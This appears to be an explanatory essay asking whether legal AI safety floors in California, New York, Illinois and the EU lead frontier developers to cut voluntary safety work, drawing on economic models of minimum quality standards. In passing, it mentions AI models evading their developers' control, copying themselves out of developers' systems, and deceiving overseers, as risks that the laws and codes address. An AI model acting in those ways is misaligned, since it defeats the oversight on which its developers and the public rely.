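# Do mandatory AI safety minimums become de facto maximums?

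## What the claim means and which AI rules it concerns

A mandatory safety minimum, or floor, is a level of safety practice that companies must legally meet but may exceed. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union began enforcing its own in August 2026.

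A common objection to such laws is that they lead the most careful companies to do less. Once a minimum exists, the argument goes, managers and lawyers start to treat it as enough. Companies that did less than the minimum improve to meet it, but companies that voluntarily did more cut back to it. If the cutbacks reduce safety more than the improvements increase it, the law makes everyone less safe.

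Whether mandatory AI safety minimums become de facto maximums is an open empirical question. It is also ambiguous, because people who say "the floor becomes the ceiling" can mean quite different things.

### Three claims under one slogan

Some people mean a legal maximum, which is a rule that forbids governments or courts to demand more than the stated level. A federal statute that set a national standard and barred the states from exceeding it would be one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that the White House asked Congress for something along these lines in March 2026. The state laws already contain small legal maximums. California's SB 53 displaces city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). A legal maximum limits what governments can require, but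 companies can still do more, so it doesn't reduce anyone's safety effort by itself.

More often people mean a de facto maximum, a minimum at which companies stop, or to which they retreat, though the law lets them do more. This is a prediction about behavior, and no reading of the statutes can settle it. On paper the three state laws are plainly floors. Each declares its duties cumulative with duties under other law, and California and Illinois add that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures better than industry best practice. (New York's act has no such sentence. It would be surprising if that made a difference.)

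The remaining claim is that companies neglect every risk the rule does not list, which concerns where effort goes more than how much there is. Suppose a developer spends 5 units on safety, 3 of them on bioweapons misuse and 2 on chatbots that encourage delusions in vulnerable users. A law then requires work on bioweapons only, and the developer moves all 5 units to that. It exceeds the legal requirement by more than it would have with the old split, but it now spends nothing on the chatbot risk. Data on total safety budgets would not show this shift.

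### Crowding out is a comparison with what would have happened anyway

Overcompliance is safety effort beyond what the law requires. Crowding out is a fall in voluntary effort that the requirement causes. If a developer puts in an amount *s*₁ of safety effort with the rule in place and would have put in *s*₀ without it, crowding out is *s*₀ − *s*₁ when that number is positive, but nobody observes *s*₀.

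People can observe effort before the law, but comparing it with effort afterward can mislead in both directions. A developer might drop from 9 units to 7 in the year after a law passes. If commercial pressure would have pushed it down to 6 without the law, then the law kept its effort 1 unit higher than it would have been. Another developer might rise from 9 to 10, when growing risks would have led it to 12 without the law. In that case the law crowded out 2 units, even though effort rose after it passed.

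Bunching, an unusual concentration of companies just on the passing side of a threshold, is similarly weak evidence that a minimum has become a maximum. Suppose five developers spend 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3 units on safety, the law then requires 4, and a year later all five spend exactly 4. Every company in the cluster raised its spending, and no voluntary effort above the minimum disappeared, because there wasn't any. Showing a retreat requires evidence that some of the clustered companies used to be above the line, and some reason to think they would have stayed there without the law.

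In other industries, researchers can sometimes estimate a rule's effect by comparing companies it covers with similar companies it doesn't. That is much harder for frontier AI because there are few frontier developers, the same laws apply to most of the leading ones at about the same time, and much else changed in the same months. For example, CSIS describes the federal government turning toward deregulation while the states were legislating. If a developer weakened its safety practices in 2026, the state laws would be one of several possible explanations.

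### Three developers and a requirement of 4

Suppose developers A, B and C spend 2, 5 and 9 units on safety, and a new law requires 4. (The units can stand for staff, computing power, delayed releases or whatever else safety costs.) Here are three things that could happen, next to the situation with no rule:

| | A | B | C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | 5 | 9 | 5.3 | 2 |
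| Plain floor | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6.0 | 4 |
| Full retreat | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Leaders pull ahead | 4 | 6 | 10 | 6.7 | 4 |

With a plain floor, A rises and B and C stay where they are. In the last row, B and C respond to A's improvement by doing more, perhaps so that customers can tell them apart from A. The objection predicts full retreat, which cuts the industry's total from 16 units to 12 and its average from 5.3 to 4, but doubles the lowest value from 2 to 4.

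A's improvement adds 2 units, so the industry average falls below its level without the law only if B and C together cut more than 2. If C falls from 9 to 7 and B stays the same, the average doesn't change. Showing that a leader cut back somewhat after a law passed therefore isn't enough to establish the objection.

Whether full retreat is a bad outcome depends on how companies' safety efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew the relevant distinction in a 1983 article on public goods, *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*. On a low-lying island where each landowner builds a stretch of dike, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so extra height elsewhere is wasted. With missile defense, one successful interception protects everybody, so only the best effort counts.

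Frontier AI has risks of both types. Someone who wants a model's help with a pathogen will go to whichever capable model refuses least, so protection depends mostly on the weakest developer. For that risk, full retreat is a clear gain and exactly as good as the other two outcomes with a rule, since the lowest value is 4 in all three. But if C's 9 units go toward methods to detect deception in models, and C publishes them for A and B to use, C's work protects everyone. Cutting it to 4 could lose far more protection than A's extra 2 units add. C's own safeguards also matter more than the average or the minimum would suggest if C has the most dangerous model.

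One can score each outcome as *w* times the lowest value plus (1 − *w*) times the average, where *w* is the weight on the weakest developer. With no rule, the score is 5.33 − 3.33*w*. After full retreat, it is 4 for any *w*. Even in this worst case for the objectors, the law therefore scores higher than no rule whenever *w* is above 0.4. The 0.4 threshold depends on the invented numbers, but the example shows that someone could accept the prediction of full retreat and still reasonably support the law.

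This defense works only if the law covers the weakest developer that could do serious harm. If the example also includes a developer D, which spends 1 unit and which the law doesn't reach because it is too small or operates elsewhere, the lowest value is 1 with or without the law. Full retreat then lowers the average from 4.25 to 3.25 without raising the lowest value.

### Where the idea comes from

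The worry is older than AI. In 1972 a British committee under Lord Robens, who had recently headed the National Coal Board, reported on safety and health at work. Britain had several overlapping factory, mining and agricultural statutes, with hundreds of detailed regulations under them. The committee thought there was too much law, and that its volume led employers and workers to see safety as something inspectors impose from outside. In its view, this fed the apathy behind many accidents. It wanted companies to regulate themselves more. Parliament responded with the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which gave employers a broad duty to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable" and required most of them to write down a safety policy.

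Ten years later, the American political scientists Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan made a related case in *Going by the Book*. They distinguished "good apples", companies broadly willing to act responsibly, from "bad apples", which are not. Bad apples may need inspectors who apply uniform rules to the letter. Good apples treated the same way become resentful, cooperate less, and put their effort into whatever the inspector will write up, even when their own managers think other hazards are worse. Bardach and Kagan thus describe both how minimums become de facto maximums and how companies come to neglect unlisted risks.

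Neither work measured crowding out in the sense above. The committee relied on testimony and judgment, and Bardach and Kagan relied largely on interviews. Both objected to detailed rules and rigid enforcement, not to legal minimums in general. The 1974 Act was itself a broadly worded mandatory minimum. This distinction matters for AI because the new state laws contain very few detailed technical rules.

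### What the present minimums require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the template for the other two state laws. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework (a document on how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models) and follow it. The framework has to cover ten topics, among them:

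- how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, and what it does about them;
- how it protects unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft;
- how it uses outside parties to assess risks;
- how it handles risks from its own internal use of its models.

Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Frontier developers of every size must publish basic facts about new models, report critical safety incidents and refrain from retaliating against safety staff who warn of dangers. But only large developers can be fined for breaking the publication and reporting rules, and the same is true in New York and Illinois.

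The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. For the neglect claim, every other risk counts as unlisted, including many that people worry about in chatbots, such as discrimination or emotional dependence.

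The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Unlike California's law, it requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", and it gives them 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules on reporting and publication, so this minimum can rise without a new statute.

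The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further in one respect by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other, the fee may not depend on the findings, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that neither of the other two states requires this. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. The act does not require the auditor to assess whether the framework was ambitious enough.

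The EU's AI Act legally requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI spells out how to comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance in another adequate way and may face more requests for information. The European Commission dates the Act's duties for these providers from August 2, 2025, and its power to enforce them from a year later.

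The Code is more specific than the American laws. Its list of risks includes harmful manipulation, which none of the three state laws covers. Signatories must bring in qualified outside evaluators for each new model, unless it counts as about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The Code recommends giving evaluation teams at least twenty business days with a model before release. Security must be good enough to stop insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems, and outside attackers without state backing.

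| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | From 10²⁵, if deployed in the EU |
| Outside checks | Developer describes its own approach | Developer describes its own approach | Yearly compliance audit | Outside evaluators for most new models |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
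| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

The European fines can be much larger than California's. The European ceiling is the higher of its two figures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), so a company with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million. California's $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

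A company that serves all these markets must either satisfy the strictest rule on each point or use different safety practices in different places, which seems impractical for a single model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) already treats the three state laws together as a de facto national standard. These rules do little to bind deployers, the companies that build products and services on someone else's model. The state laws put their safety duties on developers.

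### How high is the American minimum?

In one sense, the mandatory minimum is not very high. The state laws require large developers to have thresholds, mitigations and security practices, to publish them and to follow them. They don't specify where the thresholds should be or how good the security must be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this design for California, arguing that companies should choose their own practices, with the government verifying their claims, because they hold much of the technical expertise. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

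Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter federal rules, objects that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. This seems true of the three state laws. It is less clearly true of the AI Act, which requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, though regulators have barely begun to test how much they must do. Like Britain's 1974 Act, the state laws require a written safety policy, but they leave out that Act's general duty to keep people safe. New York came close to adopting such a duty. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier version of RAISE prohibited the release of models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the amended act has no such clause.

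Legislators also set the level low for political reasons. Newsom had vetoed a tougher California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, that bill included annual independent audits, the capability to shut a model down completely, and penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the heaviest proposals stalled and the bills that passed mostly mirrored what industry was already doing. In SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but complained that not all of them reported consistently.

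Leading developers can't save much by retreating to the legal minimum, because the law still requires them to have a framework. But they could save a lot by writing a vaguer one, with looser thresholds, fewer tests and less access for outsiders, and still comply. Anyone looking for a de facto maximum in American frontier AI therefore has to compare the contents of the frameworks and the work behind them, because the fact that every large developer publishes one is very weak evidence either way.

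A minimum could become a maximum through several channels:

- Competition may punish a leader for extra safety work that its rivals can legally skip, or may stop rewarding it once every company can advertise that it meets the standard.
- Motivation may fade when people who did safety work out of conviction start to see it as compliance.
- Checklists may draw staff away from risks that are hard to measure and toward the items that an auditor or regulator inspects.
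- Liability protection, whether through a safe harbor (a provision that shields companies that meet stated conditions) or through a defense in court that the company followed the regulations, may remove the legal reason to do more.
- Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, may bar the states from raising the requirement later.
- Laws that penalize a company for breaking its own published commitments may teach it to commit to less.
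- Minimums that regulators raise to match the best current practice may give the leaders a reason to hold back, or to keep quiet about what they can do.

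## Competition: how a minimum changes what leaders and laggards choose

Economists have modelled minimum quality standards for decades, mostly for ordinary consumer products. In a typical model, two or three companies choose the quality of their products, with higher quality costing more, and then compete for buyers. The economist adds a legal minimum and works out what each company would do. If safety is one kind of quality, these models bear directly on whether leaders cut back when the law forces laggards to improve.

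In some standard models, the leader responds to a minimum by improving. In others it cuts back part of the way, but in none does it fall to the minimum. In a newer model built for AI, the leader does drop all the way to the minimum, under fairly specific conditions.

### Why a leader might do more

The classic result goes against the objection. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) considers an industry in which the cost of quality, such as spending on research, doesn't grow with the number of units sold. Companies first choose their quality and then set prices. Buyers differ in how much they will pay for quality, so without a rule one company makes a good, expensive product and the other makes a poor, cheap one. This difference protects both companies, because if their products were identical, each would undercut the other until neither earned anything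 on a sale.

Now the law sets a minimum somewhat above the laggard's quality. The laggard improves, the two products become more alike, and the firms compete harder on price. In the model, the leader responds by improving its own product, even though it already met the minimum, but it can restore only part of the gap. Prices therefore fall relative to quality, and every buyer is better off.

A minimum raises the leader's quality, but only slightly. Pezzino (2006), in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, calculates the effect for a version of the model with specific cost curves. Without a minimum, the leader's quality is 0.127 and the laggard's is 0.024. For each unit that the minimum adds to the laggard's quality, the leader's quality rises by about 0.14 units and the leader's profit falls. The leader therefore has good reason to oppose a minimum,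 even though it would raise its quality if one passed.

### Why it matters how the companies compete

Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, keeps the fixed costs but changes the second stage so that companies choose how much to sell. The market then determines the price, as might happen if companies had to build capacity in advance. He finds that a mild minimum always lowers total welfare, the sum of profits and buyers' gains.

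The leader doesn't cut back here either, so this result doesn't support the objection. In Pezzino's solution of the same model, the leader goes up by about 0.04 for each unit by which the minimum raises the laggard. The response is weaker than under price competition because companies that compete on quantity still earn a margin when their products are similar, so the leader has less to gain from restoring the gap. Prices also fall less. For each unit the minimum rises, buyers gain about 0.10 in the model's units, compared with 0.28 under price competition, and the leader loses about 0.14. Welfare falls because profits fall by more than buyers gain.

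This measure of welfare leaves out harm to people who neither buy nor sell the product. That omission is serious for safety products, which Ronnen names as a case where benefits to outsiders strengthen the argument for a minimum. Valletti's result therefore gives little reason to oppose a minimum meant to protect the public.

A third company changes more than the mode of competition does. Pezzino compares his own three-company model with one that the economist Carlo Scarpa published in 1998, in which three companies compete on price:

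| Model | Change in leader's quality per unit rise in the minimum | Average quality bought | Profits plus buyers' gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies, price | +0.14 | Rises | Rise |
| Two companies, quantity | +0.04 | Rises | Fall |
| Three companies, price | −0.06 | Falls | Fall |
| Three companies, quantity | +0.01 | Rises | Fall |

(These figures hold for small increases in the minimum that don't drive anyone out of the market.)

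In Scarpa's model, the leader cuts back because of the middle company. When the law forces the laggard to improve, the middle company improves too, to stay distinct from it, which brings it closer to the leader. The leader now faces a stronger competitor and lower prices. The extra revenue from improving further would no longer cover the cost, so the leader saves money by doing a little less.

Average quality falls in the same model because the two cheaper products gain customers, some of whom previously bought nothing. Pezzino's figures imply that the average would have risen if every company had kept its market share. Whether the fall is bad for AI safety depends on whether the additional users add risk.

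### Brands, and leaders that cut back

Buyers also care about things other than quality. *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* (Garella, 2003) adds preferences over brand or design to a two-company model with price competition, and makes one company better at producing quality than the other. In this model, the leader does lower its quality in response to a minimum standard.

Brand loyalty already protects both companies from a ruinous price war, so the leader has less need for a quality gap. Its gain from better quality depends mostly on how many customers it has. When the laggard improves, it takes some of those customers, so the leader gains less from each further improvement.

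In one of Garella's numerical examples, the unregulated qualities are 4/9 for the leader and 1/9 for the laggard. A minimum of 1/6 raises the laggard's quality by 1/18. By his formula, the leader's quality falls by 1/36, half as much as the laggard's rises, to 5/12, which is still far above the minimum. But the leader has more customers, and average quality weighted by market share falls from about 0.333 to 0.323.

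Farzin and Akao (2013), in *Environmental quality in a differentiated duopoly facing a minimum quality standard*, find a similar response without price competition. In their model, two companies with fixed market shares compete only on environmental quality. When one company improves, the other can earn less from improving. The leader, which has lower costs, therefore cuts its quality when the law forces its rival to improve, but it stays above the minimum.

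Frontier AI doesn't match any of these cases closely. It has more than two serious developers. They compete on price, but computing capacity limits how much each can sell, which makes the competition more like competing on quantity. Their customers also have preferences unrelated to safety, such as which model writes better code or already works with their other software. Those preferences seem to make Garella's result more applicable. It seems reasonable to treat the direction of the leader's response as unknown and to expect a partial adjustment either way.

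### When buyers can't see what they are paying for

All the results so far assume that buyers know how good each product is. If they don't, a minimum can affect the leader even if every company already exceeds it.

Garella considers a case where buyers know the leader's quality but are unsure about a new entrant's. With the same cost and brand parameters as in his earlier example, suppose the entrant's true quality is 0.2, but buyers think it is equally likely to be 0. They expect 0.1, and the leader's best choice of quality is 0.45. The government then sets a minimum of 0.1, which both companies easily meet. Buyers now know the entrant's quality is at least 0.1, so they expect 0.15. This makes the leader's reputation less of an advantage, and its best choice falls to 0.425 even though the entrant hasn't changed anything.

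This version of the objection deserves some attention in AI because the state laws largely require what the major developers were already doing. If customers take "complies with California law" to mean "safe enough", a developer may find it harder to win business by having a much better framework.

By contrast, Garella and Petrakis (2008), in *Minimum quality standards and consumers information*, study markets with more than two companies where buyers can't judge quality precisely. They find that a minimum raises the return on investing in quality by changing what buyers believe. They think this outweighs companies' strategic reasons to invest less, and suggest pharmaceuticals as an example. The two papers differ in which companies buyers distrust. A minimum can help every company in an industry if it makes the whole industry more credible, but it hurts the leader if it reassures buyers only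 about the leader's rival.

Minimums may also reduce the number of competitors. In the model in *The Minimum Safety Standard, Consumers' Information, and Competition*, a safety standard leads to a monopoly when buyers can't observe safety. Buehler and Schuett (2014), in *Certification and minimum quality standards when some consumers are uninformed*, find that when few buyers are informed, companies will meet an ambitious certification standard, and certification works better than a mandatory minimum because it discourages new companies less. This suggests that a certificate set above the legal minimum could restore some of the leader's reward for doing more, but only if customers cared about the certificate.

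### A minimum on deployers that makes AI less safe

Often one company develops a general-purpose AI model and another, the deployer, adapts it for a particular use, such as a medical assistant. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a safety minimum on the deployer alone can cause the developer to do less on safety, and that the finished product can be less safe than it would be with no law.

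In the simplest version of their model, safety is a single number. The developer brings the technology to level *g*, and the deployer then brings it to a final level *f*, which can't be lower than *g*. Revenue is *r* for each unit of final safety, of which the developer gets a share *δ* and the deployer gets the rest. Their payoffs are:

- developer: *δrf* − *c*₀*g*²
- deployer: (1 − *δ*)*rf* − *c*₁(*f* − *g*)²

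The constants *c*₀ and *c*₁ measure how costly safety is for each company. Because costs are squared, each unit a company adds costs it more than the last. The regulator first announces the minimums, then the companies agree on *δ*, the developer invests, and finally the deployer invests. Either company can walk away, in which case both get zero.

If *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the companies split revenue equally, the deployer earns 0.5 for each unit of safety it adds. It keeps adding safety until the next unit would cost 0.5, which happens at 0.25 regardless of how much the developer supplied. The developer faces the same trade-off and also supplies 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 in revenue and pays 0.0625 in costs, for a payoff of 0.1875.

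Now suppose the law requires deployers to reach 0.49, slightly less than the finished product's safety without the rule. If the developer contributes nothing, the deployer must do all 0.49 itself or leave the market. It stays, because the work costs 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, a profit of 0.0049. The developer therefore cuts its contribution to 0, since it then earns 0.245 at no cost, compared with 0.1875 without the rule. Final safety falls to 0.49.

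Without the law, if the developer supplied nothing, the deployer would still add only 0.25, so final safety would be 0.25 and the developer's revenue would halve. The minimum guarantees that the deployer will make up most of the shortfall.

The same reasoning shows which minimums reduce safety. If the minimum is *m* and the developer supplies nothing, it earns 0.5*m*, which is more than 0.1875 whenever *m* is above 0.375. The deployer avoids a loss as long as *m* is at most 0.5. A deployer minimum below 0.375 therefore changes nothing, while one strictly between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers final safety to exactly the minimum. A minimum just above 0.375 does the most harm, reducing safety by almost a quarter of its original level.

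Laufer and colleagues prove that a range like this exists for any values of the costs and revenue and for any split in which both companies get something. The core of the proof is that when the minimum is only slightly below the unregulated level, a developer that retreats to it loses almost no revenue but avoids substantial work. The theorem doesn't give the size of the safety loss, which is only 2% for a minimum of 0.49 in the worked case.

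The developer stops working on safety entirely only if the equal split is fixed. In the paper's version of the 0.49 example, the companies renegotiate the split after learning about the law and choose the one that maximizes their joint payoff. The developer then takes 87.75% of the revenue and supplies 0.245 instead of 0. Final safety is 0.49 in either case, so the product still gets worse.

The authors also simulated 49,686 games in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. Some minimums backfired in these games too, when they were just below the unregulated safety level and applied mainly to the deployer. In some examples where the rule applied only to the deployer, the developer put all of its effort into performance and left safety to the deployer.

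### Why companies might want to be bound

The same model provides a strong case for minimums. If the rules require a safety level of at least 0.5 from the developer and a final level of at least 1 from the deployer, each adds 0.5 at a cost of 0.25 and earns 0.5 in revenue. Safety doubles to 1, and both payoffs rise from 0.1875 to 0.25.

| Rule | Developer supplies | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
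|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Deployer must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.178 | 0.238 |
| Developer 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

(All rows use the equal split. In the third row the deployer only breaks even, and the model assumes that it stays.)

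A strict minimum on the deployer alone also raises safety to 1, but the developer supplies just enough safety to keep the deployer from leaving and captures all the profit. In this model, a deployer minimum backfires only when it is weak and the developer has no minimum. A minimum on the developer alone doesn't backfire in the worked case, because the deployer still adds its usual 0.25 on top.

Both companies prefer the last row, but a voluntary agreement wouldn't get them there. If the developer supplies the agreed 0.5, the deployer does better by breaking its promise and adding only 0.25. Final safety is then 0.75, the deployer gets 0.3125 instead of 0.25, and the developer gets 0.125, less than if it had never made the agreement. The developer can foresee this, so it doesn't invest the extra amount. A law that binds both companies makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues call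 this a commitment device and suggest that it may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

Their two companies are partners, but the same logic applies to rivals. For example, two developers might each have to spend 1 to produce a unit of safety, and lose another 1 in sales if the rival doesn't match it. Each unit is worth 1.5 to each company, whoever supplies it, because it makes a disaster that would damage the whole industry less likely. A developer that supplies a unit alone loses 0.5, but if both supply one, each gains 2. Both would therefore benefit from a law requiring each to supply a unit, which is roughly Anthropic's collective-action argument for regulation.

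In this example neither company would exceed the minimum, because a second unit poses the same dilemma as the first. Neither company exceeds it in the last row of the table either. The companies bunch at the minimum, but they do more than they would have done without the law, so the law doesn't crowd out any voluntary effort.

A minimum that raises rivals' costs narrows the cost gap between them and a leader already above the minimum, which makes the leader's existing safety effort more affordable. Whether the leader then does more depends on how sales respond to the gap. If customers leave at an increasing rate as the gap widens, each extra unit of safety loses the leader fewer sales when the gap is smaller, so it might do more.

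### A second AI model, without backfiring

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, also models a developer whose technology passes to deployers, and finds that minimums don't backfire. In his model, deployers compete for customers and lose money from safety accidents, through lost reputation or penalties. Both the developer and the deployers can reduce accidents by investing in safety, for instance by collecting more training data. The developer invests first. It then bargains with each deployer over a fee for using the model, and the deployers decide how much safety to add.

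The key difference is in how deployers respond to the developer, as a simple version of Tsoy's formula shows. Suppose the developer contributes *x* and a deployer adds *k*, at a cost of 1 per unit, and the expected cost of accidents is 100/(*x* + *k*). The deployer's total cost is lowest when *x* + *k* = 10, so the deployer always tops up to 10 unless the developer has already exceeded it. If the developer contributes 4, the deployer adds 6, and if the developer contributes 2, the deployer adds 8.

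A minimum of 9 on the final product therefore does nothing, since deployers were going to reach 10 anyway. If the minimum is 12, deployers have to do more, and Tsoy proves that the developer doesn't reduce its own investment in response. Final safety never falls. (A very strict minimum could still make the technology unprofitable, so that deployers don't adopt it or the developer leaves the market.)

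A minimum on the developer can leave the final product no safer. If the law makes the developer contribute 6 instead of 4, the deployers cut their own work by the same amount, from 6 to 4, and final safety stays at 10. The rule improves the product only once the developer's contribution alone exceeds the total the deployers were aiming for. Tsoy correctly emphasizes that the total doesn't fall, but in the terms used here this is complete crowding out of the deployers' extra effort. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, by contrast, the deployer keeps adding the same amount, so the whole increase reaches the final product.

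### Which assumptions make the difference

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's quadratic costs and its lack of explicit bargaining and competition between deployers. The costs and bargaining do seem to matter, but competition doesn't seem crucial, because his results about minimums hold even when the deployers' products are very weak substitutes and barely compete.

In the model of Laufer and colleagues, a deployer that faces no rule adds a fixed amount, so a developer that cuts back gets a worse final product and less revenue. The prospect of that loss keeps the developer investing, and a minimum on the deployer removes it. In Tsoy's model, deployers make up for the developer's cuts even without a law, so a minimum below their target gives the developer no guarantee it didn't already have. He shows that this result holds under other assumptions about how accidents decline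 with investment, but he keeps the cost of each unit of investment constant.

The timing of payment matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies settle their shares before the developer invests, so the developer's share doesn't shrink if it pushes extra work onto the deployer. In Tsoy's model, they bargain afterward, so a deployer that has to do more of the safety work gains less from the AI model and will pay a lower fee.

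This second change alone eliminates backfiring in the worked case. Costs remain quadratic, but the companies agree on a lump-sum fee after the developer has invested, and the fee is half of the deployer's revenue net of its safety costs. Without a rule, the developer supplies 0.25 and the deployer adds 0.50, so final safety is 0.75. No deployer minimum below 0.75 now makes the developer cut back, because the developer would pay half of the deployer's additional costs through a lower fee.

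The backfiring theorem covers every split of revenue and every level of costs within its own setup, but it depends on a contract that lets the developer shift work without paying for it.

### Which model fits frontier AI?

For everyday failures such as toxic replies or bad legal advice, Tsoy's model seems more realistic. A deployer can often add filters or further training if the underlying AI model isn't safe enough for its customers, and it is directly harmed when its chatbot fails embarrassingly. Safety work also presumably yields less as the product gets safer, which Tsoy's accident costs capture. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, by contrast, raising safety from 0.75 to 1 costs a deployer no more than raising it from 0.25 to 0.50.

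Developers also usually set the price of access after training a model, which fits Tsoy's order of events better. A long-term contract with a fixed revenue share would fit the other order. Tsoy also assumes that deployers can replace the developer's safety work unit for unit at a constant cost, which is probably too optimistic, since many deployers can't inspect or retrain the model they use. The backfiring result is still a reasonable warning for lawmakers who want to regulate only the uses of AI, with a minimum a little below what the market already provides.

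The theorem is not a strong objection to the present frontier laws, because it concerns a minimum on deployers alone and those laws put their duties on developers. If anything, Tsoy's result about developer minimums is more relevant, because it implies that deployers might reduce their own safety efforts. But most deployers probably do little about the catastrophic risks that the state laws cover, so they have little to cut. A company that builds a customer-service bot, for example, doesn't protect the developer's weights from theft or test whether the model would deceive its overseers.

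Neither model was designed for such risks. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic ones and analyzes only lower-impact errors, whose frequency falls predictably with more data. Laufer and colleagues represent safety from every kind of harm as a single number and assume that revenue rises with it. But buyers can't easily observe how well a model resists misuse by a bioterrorist, and most victims of a failure would not be customers, so this kind of safety probably brings in very little revenue. In Laufer and colleagues' model, with both costs at 1, final safety without regulation is *r*/2. If *r* is 0.05 instead of 1, the companies together supply 0.025, which is the most a minimum could crowd out.

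The same problem affects the older models. Ronnen's leader improves because customers will pay for the difference, and Garella's cuts back because fewer customers are paying for it. If customers can't see the difference, both effects should be weak. Yet the major developers had safety frameworks before any law required them. Their reasons must then include some that these models leave out, such as conviction, fear of lawsuits or a wish to influence future rules. (All of the models take the minimum as given, so a company can't hold back in order to keep a future standard low.)

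Rivalry between frontier developers is also largely missing from these models. Laufer and colleagues model only one developer. Tsoy argues in an appendix that adding more would change the fees but not the amount of safety investment, as long as deployers find it hard to switch developers. That argument doesn't cover a race in which a developer skips tests to release its model a month before a competitor.

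The commitment argument handles both problems better. It doesn't need customers who can judge safety, only developers that would accept the cost of more safety if their rivals had to bear it too. For catastrophic risk, this seems like the most plausible way that competition and a minimum interact, and it is a reason to have a minimum. But a law can commit developers only to what it requires. The American laws let each developer choose its own thresholds and tests, so a careful developer gets little assurance that its rivals will match the expensive parts of its work, and it faces nearly as much competitive pressure as before.

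## Motivation: whether being required to act weakens the will to do more

The major frontier developers did safety work that no law required, presumably partly out of conviction. The psychological version of the objection is that a legal requirement weakens that conviction, so people who would willingly have done a lot of safety work do less once the law requires some of it.

A requirement might weaken people's will to do more in several ways. They may take it as a sign of distrust and respond with less effort, or they may lose the sense of having chosen to act. Even if they don't feel insulted, they may change their idea of how much is enough and start to treat meeting the statute as all that responsible conduct requires.

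### The experiment behind the claim

Most of the evidence comes from *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006), in which pairs of students played a simple game. One student, the agent, gets 120 points and can transfer any number of them to the other, the principal, who receives two points for each point transferred. An agent who cared only about money would transfer nothing. Before the agent decides, the principal can leave the choice free or impose a minimum transfer of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. Each pair plays once, anonymously.

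Each agent states in advance how much they would transfer under each of the principal's two possible choices. The experimenters therefore observe what the same person would do with and without the requirement, which nobody can observe for an AI developer.

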